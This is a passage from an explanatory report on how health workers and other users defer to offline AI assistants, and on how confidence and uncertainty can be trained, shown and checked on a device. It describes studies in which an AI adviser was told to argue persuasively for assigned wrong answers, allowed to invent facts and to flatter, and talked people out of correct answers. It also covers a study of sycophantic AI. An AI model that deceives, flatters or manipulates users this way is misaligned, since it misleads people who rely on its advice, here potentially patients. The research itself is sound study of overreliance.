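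The setting is unusually close to offline clinical use, but the evidence is thin. All the results come from one synthetic patient, and the fixed rules that scored the replies may have misjudged some unexpected wordings. The percentages are the share of models that failed in this one case, and they could change considerably with a different patient. The false alarm results need to be weighed against those for the real deterioration later in the simulation, because a model that treats every abnormal number as an emergency would fail all the false alarms and still respond to every real emergency.

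*RealICU*, a benchmark that uses real intensive-care records, finds that leading models tend to anchor, holding on to an early judgement when later evidence should change it. If an assistant decides from a faulty sensor's reading that a patient is in danger, a normal reading from a replacement sensor may not change its answer enough.

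## How far users defer to assistants

A wrong answer from the clinic's assistant harms a patient only if the health worker acts on it. *Deference* means adopting the assistant's answer. *Overreliance* is deferring to a wrong answer, and *underreliance* is rejecting a right one.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) recommends measuring deference, which is a behaviour, separately from trust, which is an attitude, because people can trust a system without having assessed its advice. They can also use a system they distrust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted AI's mathematics, but one said it was the only help available at two in the morning. A health worker with no network and no colleague on shift is in a similar position, so her opinion of the assistant may be a poor guide to how often she will follow its advice.

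### Following an adviser that keeps being wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments on whether people stop following an assistant that misleads them. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were shrunk to the same size. Participants then discussed five of their answers with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those questions again.

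The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. The adviser argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, which gave it a good, mixed or bad record. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Participants who received feedback saw the correct answer after each conversation. The table gives the share of participants who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

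| Experiment | Feedback | Participant's view before the last conversation | Good record | Mixed record | Bad record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | no | unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | yes | confident and right | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | no | confident and right | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | yes | confident, right or wrong | 90% | 55% | not tested |
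| 4, human adviser | yes | confident, right or wrong | 51% | 45% | not tested |

When people received feedback, they followed an adviser with a bad record less often than one with a good record. In the first experiment, however, the adviser with the bad record still changed 61% of minds after four confirmed errors. Without feedback, an adviser's record made no difference.

The first two experiments took place at different times, so in the third, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. They also made the adviser's task harder by ending with the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), on which the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Without feedback, the adviser with a bad record persuaded 48% of participants, and the one with a good record persuaded 38%. That gap could easily be due to chance,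 so it isn't evidence that people prefer bad advice, but there was no sign that four wrong answers in a row had reduced the adviser's influence.

The 67% figure also shows overreliance, because the adviser with the good record was wrong in that last conversation. After feedback confirmed its four right answers, people accepted the false one more often than they did without feedback (67% against 38%). They had learned from the feedback how reliable the adviser was on average, which didn't help them spot an exception. A health worker who has seen her assistant prove right about dozens of patients could be similarly unprepared for the one with the cold finger.

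Much of the adviser's influence came from the conversation. Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line message that gave an answer without an argument. Without feedback, this message changed 19% of minds when the adviser had a good record and 16% when it had a bad one.

### Trust that starts high

In the fourth experiment, people ended up agreeing with the AI adviser in 83% of conversations and with the human adviser in 65%, including conversations where they agreed from the start. When the first conversation began with a disagreement, before either adviser had a track record, the AI persuaded 83% of people and the human 50%. A good track record raised the AI's success rate only slightly above 83%. Jones and colleagues conclude that reliance on AI starts high and falls when people see evidence of errors, instead of growing as the AI's track record improves.

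The human advisers were other paid participants, who often knew little about the question and had to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a health worker would follow advice from an AI on her phone over advice from an experienced colleague.

People also noticed more errors than their later behaviour suggests. When participants who received no feedback disagreed with the adviser in the first four conversations of the third experiment, it persuaded 81% of them if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. They resisted many of the false answers, but this didn't make them more sceptical of the adviser in the last conversation. In the first experiment, participants rated the adviser with the bad record at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, even though 61% of them had just adopted its last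 answer.

Participants who rated themselves more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade. Those who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade. The AI was more successful when its first message flattered the participant, but Jones and colleagues didn't vary flattery at random, so they can't say whether it was the cause.

### From puzzles to patients

Overreliance could be more or less common in the clinic than in these experiments. Jones and colleagues told the AI to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible and allowed it to make things up. An ordinary assistant makes mistakes by accident and may hedge or back down when challenged. GPT-4.5 is also much larger than the models that run on phones. If a small model argues less convincingly, its influence may be closer to that of the one-line messages.

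Participants had no financial reason to answer correctly, whereas a health worker has a patient to protect and may check more carefully. But the instructions had warned participants that the adviser might be wrong, and all of them had committed to an answer before the conversation. Someone who consults an assistant before forming a view has no answer of her own to compare with the assistant's. Across the four experiments, the AI had an estimated 60% chance of talking a person out of a correct answer if the person had been 90% confident, and an 82% chance if the person had been 50% confident.

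None of the questions involved a sensor reading or a patient. A health worker can look at the patient's lips and count breaths, evidence the participants lacked, so the 48% is not an estimate of how often she would follow a bad assistant. The effect of feedback is more likely to carry over, because it appeared under random assignment, whether people were sure or unsure about the questions.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) also provides some evidence from medical advice. Participants read medical questions with answers from doctors or from AI, and were about as inclined to seek further care after inaccurate AI answers as after doctors' answers. The study recorded intentions, and participants didn't learn which answers were wrong.

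### Learning to correct a confidence score

People can learn to correct for misleading confidence if they find out each time whether the AI was right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's claim about which colour had more dots and its confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was correct and immediately learned the answer. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, and the researchers had set the AI to be right half the time, so participants could do better than chance only by learning what its confidence scores meant.

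Each participant saw one of four kinds of score over 50 trials. In the standard version, the AI was usually right when its score was above 50%. That threshold was 75% in the overconfident version and 25% in the underconfident version. In the reversed version, the AI was usually right when its score was low.

| Confidence scores | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
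|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

The reversed scores were the hardest to learn. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of people in that group were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a short formula. If the AI reports confidence $c$, the participant believes that its chance of being right is $v$:

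$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is the participant's general trust in the AI and $w$ is how strongly the participant responds to its confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to the prediction error $g - v$, where $g$ is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. On average, participants started with $b$ at about 0.60 and $w$ at about 0.69, so they took a confidence score of 50% to mean a 65% chance that the AI was right.

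If the AI now reports 90% confidence and is wrong, the prediction error is −0.89, because a participant with these starting values thought it was 89% likely to be right. At the typical learning rate for errors in the overconfident group (0.46), $b$ falls by 0.41 to 0.19, and the participant takes the next score of 50% to mean about 55%. By the end of the experiment, that group's average $b$ was −1.9, at which a participant would take a score of 50% to mean only 13%.

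This learning rule helps explain what Jones and colleagues found. A person who never learns whether the AI was right has no value for $g$ and so no prediction error to learn from. Li and Steyvers' experiment shows what people can learn when they all get immediate feedback, while Jones and colleagues' third experiment tests what happens without it. Both studies suggest that a handful of outcomes isn't enough. The overconfident group did little better than guessing over its first ten trials, and even after four confirmed errors, Jones and colleagues' adviser could still persuade most people who were unsure.

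Learning was easier in the dot experiment than it would be with a real on-device model, because its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Someone who knew the pattern could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. In the Apple audit, the four models' stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The health worker could learn from feedback how often such a model is right, but she could not tell which answers to believe by mentally correcting its confidence scores.

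### When the outcome arrives late or never

Neither study tested delayed outcomes, although Li and Steyvers expect them to make learning harder. What follows for the clinic is therefore inference.

If the health worker never learns what happened to her patients, she will probably keep deferring to the assistant about as much as she did at first, whether it is good or bad. Heavy use would then be weak evidence of the assistant's quality. If a hospital letter arrives three weeks later, she has to remember what the assistant told her and how confident it was. She also has to work out whether the patient recovered because of the advice or despite it. Storing each answer and its confidence on the phone would at least spare her from having to remember them.

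She could learn the wrong lesson if she finds out what happened to only some patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant assesses 100 patients and labels 20 of them emergencies. She sends those 20 to hospital, which confirms 12. Of the 80 patients the assistant calls safe, 5 are also emergencies, but she sends them home and hears nothing more. She learns of the eight false alarms but not of the five missed emergencies. Over time, she might come to doubt the assistant's warnings but still trust its reassurances, even though a false reassurance could do a patient more harm than a false alarm.

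What a user learns about an assistant's calibration applies only to the model she used. If an update makes the assistant less overconfident and she keeps discounting its confidence scores as much as before, she will trust them too little, and she will need new outcomes to discover this.

A developer could give users some of this experience in advance by storing old cases with known outcomes on the device for practice. In the dot experiment, most people finished 50 trials with feedback in about nine minutes, including the instructions. Clinical cases would take longer, and nobody has shown that practicing on stored cases changes how people treat an assistant's answers about new patients.

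### Judging a wearable by how the body feels

People who wear a health sensor every day can compare its output with how they feel. In *Wearing Trust*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 people in China, aged 61 to 76, who had used health wearables for at least four months. None of them could see how often the sensor failed or how much data it had lost, so they judged by what they could see. One participant, choosing between two similar devices, bought the one that cost more than four times as much, believing that a cheap one couldn't be accurate. Another distrusted a device that showed only a heart rate and preferred one with graphs, despite being unable to explain them fully. Frequent updates and the words "AI sleep analysis" also made devices seem more capable.

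With longer use, participants compared readings with how they felt. One believed reports of poor sleep when tired and ignored them otherwise. Another believed heart-rate readings after exercise, when the pounding was obvious, but thought high readings at other times were exaggerated.

This comparison can provide useful feedback. A person who feels wide awake has some evidence against a report of a sleepless night. But as Meng and colleagues point out, agreement with a feeling can reinforce an error if the feeling is delayed or misleading. The comparison also fails for conditions that people can't feel. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so a user who believes only the readings that match a symptom will dismiss correct warnings, and a monitor that wrongly shows normal pressure will seem accurate. The interviews didn't test the devices, so they show how people form judgements but not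 how often those judgements were wrong.

*LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs* describes a shorter study, in which 20 university students wore a wristband without a screen for four days. A cloud-based language model interpreted the sensor data and sent explanations and advice over WhatsApp. The students' average trust in AI rose from 3.25 before use to 3.80 after, on a five-point scale, and they reported paying much more attention to their heart rate and blood oxygen.

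Over the four days, the students received about 2,000 summaries and a similar number of recommendations, but the study describes no reference device for checking them. The students' trust may have grown without their knowing how large the model's errors were. One student reported being shocked by high heart-rate readings and concluded that their own judgement was "quite wrong". This student trusted the sensor, unlike Meng and colleagues' participants, who tended to trust their bodies when the two conflicted. None of them had a way to find out which was right.

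The study is weak evidence that the wearable itself raised trust, because it had no comparison group and a small sample. It also measured an attitude and didn't record how often students followed wrong advice.

### Whether running offline changes deference

No published study appears to test whether people follow offline and cloud assistants equally often when both give the same answers, or whether labeling an assistant "private" or "local" makes people think it is more accurate.

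The closest evidence on how far users defer to assistants is a survey by Seymour and Such (2022), in *Ignorance is Bliss?*. They asked 1,290 owners of voice assistants in the UK to read a description of a fictional one. In some versions it worked entirely offline, and in others it used online services from its maker or from other companies. Participants rated how much they would trust it not to fail and to work as they expected. The offline version scored about half a point higher on a seven-point scale.

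That difference may have little to do with accuracy. Some descriptions of online assistants mentioned that they stop working without a connection, which is a good reason to expect more failures. Participants also never saw an answer they could accept or reject. Adding privacy information to a plain description did not significantly change this rating, so the result does not support the idea that a reputation for privacy makes an assistant seem more reliable.

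Experienced users may expect less of a local model. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied an online forum for people who run language models on their own computers. It found that members valued privacy, control and consistent behaviour but considered open models less capable than commercial ones. The members are enthusiasts who compare models as a hobby, so a nurse given a phone with an assistant already installed may not share their view.

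A label might change how much users trust an assistant without changing how far they defer to it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real personal dilemma with an AI that tended to flatter and agree with them. Warnings about this tendency lowered their trust in the AI by less than a fifth of a standard deviation and had little effect on how far its advice influenced them. A proper test of a "local" label would show everyone the same right and wrong answers, vary only the label, and count how many people change their minds.

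### Rejecting answers that are right

Persuading users to be more sceptical would reduce overreliance but could increase underreliance. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured both on visual puzzles and on logic questions from the US law school admission test. They chose questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten. Participants chose the AI's answer in 55% to 89% of the cases where it was right, and found the right answer in 16% to 48% of the cases where it was wrong, depending on the task and on what the screen showed besides the AI's answer. The other cases where the AI was wrong weren't all deference, because a participant could reject its answer and choose another wrong one.

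On the logic questions, participants who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%, but they would have scored 60% by accepting it every time. They answered incorrectly on 37.5% of the questions the AI got right, and this underreliance lowered their score by 22.5 points. Correcting 27.5% of the AI's wrong answers raised it by only 11.

On the visual puzzles, people without AI scored 24.6%, while the groups with AI support scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. Deferring to the assistant is often sensible when it is much more likely than the user to be right. Jones and colleagues' adviser with the bad record is an extreme case in which deferring is never sensible.

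Experts can make the same mistake. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players competed in teams, each with two AI teammates. A team first agreed on its own answer, then saw both AI answers and made a final choice. The teams' own answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. When teams had no answer or weren't confident, they adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of those cases.

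Gor and colleagues report that teams failed to take up a right AI answer (underreliance) in 3.9% of opportunities and gave up their own right answer for a wrong one in 1.7%. The first figure is hard to reconcile with their finding that teams switched only 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same right answer. Underreliance rose to 64.5% when one AI repeated the team's mistake and the other had the right answer. If a health worker suspects a cold hand and an assistant agrees with her, she may likewise dismiss a second source that correctly warns of low oxygen.

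Teams could see during the games which AI answers had been right. When the two AIs disagreed, the share of cases in which teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. Teams were slower to act on an AI's mistakes. They could silence an AI teammate in the rounds where it answered on its own, but in 73% of cases they did so later than would have been best.

In the tournament, a team lost ten points whether it missed a right answer or adopted a wrong one. At the clinic, a patient could die if a health worker ignores a correct warning, while acting on a false one may lead to an unnecessary trip to hospital. A health worker who follows warnings more readily than reassurances may therefore be making good use of an unreliable assistant.

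## Telling the user what is uncertain

If the assistant told the health worker how likely its warning was to be right, she could decide which answers to check. This requires the model to state its uncertainty truthfully and the screen to present it in a way that leads her to act on it, and an assistant can do one without the other.

Models seldom give a useful warning unprompted. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) describes tests in which 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so hedging only weakly predicted whether an answer was wrong (an AUROC of 0.56). Some of the questions left out a detail that the answer depended on. Models answered 471 of these anyway, and only 27 of the answers stated an assumption or mentioned the missing detail.

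### Training a model to state its chance of being right

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to follow each answer with a confidence figure from 0 to 100. When a model is about to write that figure, it has a probability for each of the 101 possible numbers. The training adjusts those probabilities to reduce this penalty, a version of the Brier score:

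$$\text{penalty} = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability that the model writes the number $i$, and $y$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

Suppose the clinic assistant has a 70% chance of being right about a certain kind of patient. The table shows the average penalty for each of four confidence figures it could state.

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
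|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

When the penalty is the squared gap between confidence and outcome, a model that is right 70% of the time gets the lowest average penalty, 0.21, by stating 70%. If the gap were not squared, stating 70% would bring an average penalty of 0.42 and stating 100% only 0.30, so the model would learn to claim certainty. Under the squared penalty, a model that writes "50" half the time and "90" the other half averages a penalty of 0.25, even though its stated confidence averages 70%. Li, Wu and colleagues prove that the penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right.

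The training uses one answer per question and a record of whether it was right. Because it averages over many questions, nobody has to supply the true chance that an answer is right. About 2,000 questions were enough, and the training took four minutes on four data-centre graphics cards. An earlier method, SaySelf, needed 100 sampled answers for each of 90,000 questions.

These are the average results on five sets of questions, which covered trivia, arithmetic, common misconceptions and problems that require several steps.

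| Model | ECE before, in points | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.7 | 10.8 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.8 | 28.7 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Ministral 8B | 43.9 | 18.8 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The improvement carried over unevenly to new kinds of question. Llama's ECE fell from 48 points to 4 on questions like those in the training set, but only from 19 to 13 on arithmetic and from 15 to 14 on StrategyQA, whose questions require unstated reasoning steps. Qwen was still badly calibrated after training. AUROC was just below 0.7, which means a wrong answer still got higher confidence than a right one in roughly three comparisons out of ten.

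The health worker may prefer words to percentages. When Li, Wu and colleagues asked the trained Llama for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence instead of a number, its AUROC was 0.65, compared with 0.57 for the untrained model. So the model had learned more than how to fill in a number. However, three categories can't express small differences in confidence.

### A number at the end or a marker along the way

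The health worker can't tell from a figure of 40% at the end of an answer whether the doubt concerns the sensor, the patient or the medicine. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, compared such a figure with a marker that the model writes in its reasoning at the point where it is unsure of a fact. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each method and tested both on factual questions.

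For the final figure, they used the same Brier-based reward as Tan and colleagues. For the marker, a right answer earned 5 points without it and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned 0 points with the marker and lost 2 without it. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, leaving the marker out earns $5p - 2(1-p)$ on average and including it earns $3.5p$. The marker pays off when $p$ is below about 57%. It therefore works as a yes-or-no alarm whose threshold the developer fixes during training. (A further penalty discouraged the model from using it more than twice in one answer.)

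| Signal | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final figure | Accuracy | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| Final figure | Average stated confidence | 86.9% | 40.3% |
| Final figure | ECE, in points | 38.3 | 4.9 |
| Final figure | Wrong answers with confidence above 70% | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Marker | Accuracy | 17.7% | 28.5% |
| Marker | Wrong answers that carry the marker | 46% | 82% |
| Marker | Right answers that carry the marker | 3% | 36% |

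The last two rows follow from the study's averages, which give marked answers as a share of all answers. The reported starting ECE of 38.3 points looks too low, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which was 52 points. The real improvement was therefore probably larger.

The trained model's final confidence figure was much more informative at the top of the scale. In a test with repeated attempts at 500 questions, when the model stated at least 70% confidence, it succeeded 78% of the time, up from 24% before training. But it was that confident on only 62 questions. When it stated between 50% and 70%, it succeeded 38% of the time, so it was still overconfident in that range.

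The marker appeared on far more wrong answers than before, but also on more than a third of the right ones. About 41% of the unmarked answers were wrong, so the lack of a marker was weak evidence that an answer was right. Part of the gain in accuracy came from format, because the untrained model ended only 59% of its responses with a proper answer line, while the trained model almost always did.

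Guo and colleagues used both signals to decide when the model should look up documents. When they combined the marker with a small program that reads the model's internal state, the system triggered a lookup for 88% of wrong answers, compared with 15% before training. In a clinic, the same signal could prompt a request for another reading. No one has tried this, and neither form of training taught a model to treat a sensor reading as possibly wrong.

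### Uncertainty by word, by step or for the whole answer

Even a truthful signal of uncertainty can mislead people if they respond to it in an unexpected way. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of displaying uncertainty on 192 US adults, 48 in each of four groups. Nearly all had a degree and none had a medical job. Each participant answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions after seeing GPT-4o mini's answers, of which four were right and four were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web before deciding.

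Everyone read the same answers. One group saw no uncertainty information. The *word-level* group saw doubtful words shaded in red. The *relation-level* group saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty figure. The *answer-level* group saw one uncertainty bar for the whole answer.

| Display | Agreed with the AI, overall | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Accuracy |
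|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Word-level | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 4.16 | 64.8% |
| Relation-level | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Answer-level | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 4.09 | 61.7% |

Shading doubtful words made people agree with the AI more often, by about six points for right and wrong answers alike, so it did not improve accuracy. The overall effect on agreement is modest and only just statistically significant. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassures readers about individual parts of an answer. Some participants found it a useful guide to what needed checking, while others called it visual noise.

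The relation-level diagram did not change agreement, but it reduced outside checking. Participants who saw it opened links for 32% of questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group with no uncertainty display. They may have treated the diagram as a check in itself. The size of the drop in link use is doubtful because the separate rates reported for right and wrong AI answers are 12% and 20%, which can't average to 32%.

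Both the diagram and the single bar made people less sure of their own answers. None of the displays improved accuracy, and the differences in accuracy between the groups could easily be due to chance.

The displays differed in more than their level of detail. The red shading came from token probabilities, while the diagram and the bar used figures the model had stated. The researchers deliberately left all of them uncalibrated, and a better signal might have helped people more. The questions were also so hard for non-experts that even careful checking often failed. A health worker has easier checks, such as looking at the patient's lips or warming her hand. If a detailed diagram of the assistant's doubts replaced those checks, it could do more harm than in the experiment.

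Wording can matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

### Hedges in the right and wrong places

A hedge should make people reject wrong answers and accept right ones. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether it does, using recordings of a puzzle game. In the game, a person described a piece and GPT-4.1 had to find it among 24 similar ones and place it, usually out of the person's sight. It chose the right piece in 36% of the moves selected for the study. The researchers showed these moves to 210 people in the UK, in five groups, and asked whether they would accept each one.

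| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's usual message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The usual message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the usual message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. Adding hedges to about half of the wrong moves lowered acceptance of wrong moves to 36%, close to the result for people who could see the board. But the researchers had to know which moves were wrong to place those hedges, and no assistant has that knowledge.

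A real assistant has to rely on its own uncertainty, which in this study separated right moves from wrong ones no better than guessing (AUROC 0.50). The hedging rule flagged 42 moves, of which 29 (69%) were wrong, barely above the 64% expected from random flagging. On the flagged moves, acceptance fell from 87% to 49% when the AI was right and from 57% to 41% when it was wrong. The sample is small, and the drop for wrong moves could be due to chance, but the hedges clearly didn't help people choose between right and wrong moves.

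This is a concern for on-device assistants, because the stated confidence of the four small models in the Apple audit was equally uninformative. If the health worker's assistant hedged based on its stated confidence, she might ignore some correct warnings and gain little protection against false ones.

The most useful result for an assistant with a poor confidence signal involves no hedging. A precise description of what the AI had done reduced acceptance of wrong moves from 78% to 57% and left acceptance of right moves unchanged. Participants could compare the description with the instruction and spot a mismatch themselves. Similarly, if an assistant states that it has a single reading from the patient's left hand, the health worker may remember that the hand was cold.

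Poelitz and colleagues recorded what people said they would do about moves in someone else's game, whereas the health worker would be making her own decision with a patient in front of her.

### Why "this may reflect stress" still overreaches

The student in the earlier example slept six hours, less than usual. An assistant might comment, "This may reflect stress." The word "may" makes the comment less certain, but "reflect" still links the short night to stress, and the record has to support that link.

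Suppose that 30% of students are stressed in a given week, and that this student's sleep record would look the same whether or not they were stressed. Reading the record then leaves the chance of stress at 30%, yet the sentence presents stress as something the data supports. The assistant could as easily have written that the short night may reflect a fire alarm, a late film or a loose wristband. Mentioning only stress gives that untested possibility more weight than the others.

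"May" also makes the claim almost impossible to prove wrong. The claim isn't false if the student was relaxed all week, and it will seem perceptive if the student was anxious about something unrelated.

One could reasonably object that stress often disturbs sleep, so a short night makes stress slightly more likely. Zhu and colleagues excluded this kind of support by telling their judge to ignore general knowledge and consider only the record. An assistant can meet this strict standard and still mention stress by saying, "Stress can shorten sleep, but your record contains no information about stress." The student can then see that the idea comes from general knowledge and can supply the missing fact.

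Calibration training can't solve this without data on many short nights whose causes are known. The assistant can still state accurately what the record contains and lacks.

### Two answers about one oxygen reading

The health worker enters a reading of 88% and asks whether the patient is in danger. This invented answer is fluent and overconfident:

> Yes. An oxygen saturation of 88% shows that the patient is dangerously short of oxygen. The most likely cause is pneumonia. Your patient needs oxygen and an urgent transfer to hospital. I am 95% confident in this assessment.

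The patient may need a hospital. But the answer treats the reading as the patient's true oxygen level, and nothing in the evidence supports the diagnosis of pneumonia. Changing it to "may be pneumonia" would leave the same problem as with stress. The answer also gives the health worker no reason to touch the patient's hand.

A better answer separates the evidence from the conclusion:

> If she has blue lips, chest pain or trouble breathing, she needs help now, without waiting for another reading. The only measurement is one unconfirmed reading of 88% from a finger sensor. I infer from it that she may be short of oxygen. At this clinic, about one in four patients with a single low reading is having an emergency. I don't know whether her hand is cold, whether the sensor is working, how fast she is breathing or what her usual level is. The next step is to clip the sensor to your own finger and,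 if it reads normally, warm her hand and measure again. A second low reading would make an emergency much more likely, while a normal one would make it much less likely.

The urgent advice comes first because a busy reader may stop after one line. "One in four" is the 25% from the earlier example of the invented clinic, and an assistant without such local figures should leave that phrase out.

In the same example, the reading worth requesting is a second one from the patient, taken after the sensor has read normally on the health worker's own finger. Another low reading would raise the chance of an emergency to 81%, while a normal one would lower it to 5%, the rate among all unwell patients at the clinic. If the assistant asks for "more data" without saying which, she could end up collecting a fourth alarm from an unchecked sensor and learning almost nothing from it.

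### Which parts people have tried

Nobody appears to have tested this complete format with users, on sensor readings or anything else. Zhu and colleagues propose that assistants distinguish what they observed, what they inferred and what remains unknown, but they didn't test this with users.

The "measured" line has the best support, from Poelitz and colleagues' precise descriptions, although those described an AI's own move in a puzzle. The nearest evidence for the "inferred" line is Villavicencio and colleagues' single bar, which made people less sure of themselves but no more accurate. The bar showed an uncalibrated figure, so a calibrated one might have a different effect. The list of unknowns is only a proposal.

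A small study, *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested an idea related to the "next" line. Its tool for checking long AI answers groups the doubtful passages, ranks them, explains why each one matters and suggests what to do about it. Eighteen people used both this tool and a version that only showed confidence cues. With the full tool, they checked answers more efficiently, directed their effort better and found the task less demanding. The tool combined several features, so the study can't show how much the suggested actions contributed. The participants were also checking text, where the next step might be to look something up, while the health worker has to take another measurement.

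Mei and colleagues also watched 12 daily users of language models read answers written by Qwen3 8B, a model that can run on a good laptop, and then interviewed them. When readers knew little about a subject, they tended to distrust the whole text and couldn't pick out a particular claim to question. Naming a specific source of uncertainty, such as a cold hand, might help such readers more than a general warning that the assistant can make mistakes.

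Even with this layout, a model that writes all the lines itself could put pneumonia under "inferred" or leave the cold hand off the list of unknowns, and the orderly format might make the mistake harder to notice. A developer can reduce this risk by having conventional software copy the "measured" line from the sensor's log, including the time and the device, so that the model cannot alter it.

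## Checking an answer without a network

Without a network, an assistant can compare several of its own answers, consult reference works stored on the device, check a sensor reading against limits or another sensor, and ask the user. Copying the reading directly from the sensor's log prevents the assistant from altering it, but the reading may be wrong, and the assistant may draw the wrong conclusion from a correct one.

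### Asking the same question five times

Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so a second run can give a different answer. If a model puts 90% of its probability on one answer, five runs will all give that answer 59% of the time. If it is split evenly between two answers, all five runs will match about 6% of the time. A developer can therefore run the model several times and withhold the answer when the runs disagree. This works even on devices where the developer can't see the model's probabilities.

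Pandey and colleagues compared this method with signals that need only one run, including the ratio of hedging phrases to phrases in which the model checks its own work. The table shows how well each signal separated the Apple model's right answers from its wrong ones.

| Signal | Runs needed | AUROC, trivia | AUROC, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Hedging ratio | 1 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
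| Hedging ratio and stated confidence combined | 1 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Length of the answer | 1 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Agreement among five answers | 5 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Length probably helped with arithmetic because the model writes more when a problem is harder. The hedging ratio added nothing once the researchers took length into account.

Pandey and colleagues then withheld every answer whose five samples disagreed by more than a limit they had set using separate questions. Confident inventions in reply to false-premise questions fell from 75% to 3%. On factual questions, accuracy among the answers given rose from 43% to 83%, but the share of questions answered fell to 28%.

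| Outcome | One answer, always shown | Shown only if the samples agree |
|---|---|---|
| Confident inventions, 76 false-premise questions | 57 | 2 |
| Right answers, 103 factual questions | 44 | 24 |
| Wrong answers, 103 factual questions | 59 | 5 |
| No answer, 103 factual questions | 0 | 74 |

On the factual questions, the check removed 54 wrong answers and 20 right ones. For a user who insists on 80% reliability, the assistant went from far worse than no assistant to barely worth having, as its score (coverage multiplied by the margin over 80%) rose from −0.37 to 0.01.

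Some of the fall in inventions came from answering less often. However, withholding 72% of answers at random would have left inventions at about 21%, so the disagreement was informative. The accuracy figure is less certain because it is based on 29 answers and is compatible with a true rate from about 65% to 92%.

The remaining answers were still overconfident. Their ECE was 17 points, the same as assigning 100% confidence to answers that are right 83% of the time. An app that uses this check would do better to show how many of the five answers agreed than to show the model's own confidence figure.

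Five runs also take about five times as much computation as one. Pandey and colleagues consider the extra battery use and waiting time a real drawback, although a device that generates the samples in parallel can finish sooner. On a MacBook Pro, the emergency chatbot Survival LLM draws about 100 watts for 5 to 40 seconds per question, and a full battery lasts for roughly 100 to 300 answers, according to the developer's page, *Survival LLM*. With five full runs per question, the battery would last for 20 to 60 answers. A developer can save power by repeating only the questions on which a mistake would be dangerous.

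### When all five answers share a mistake

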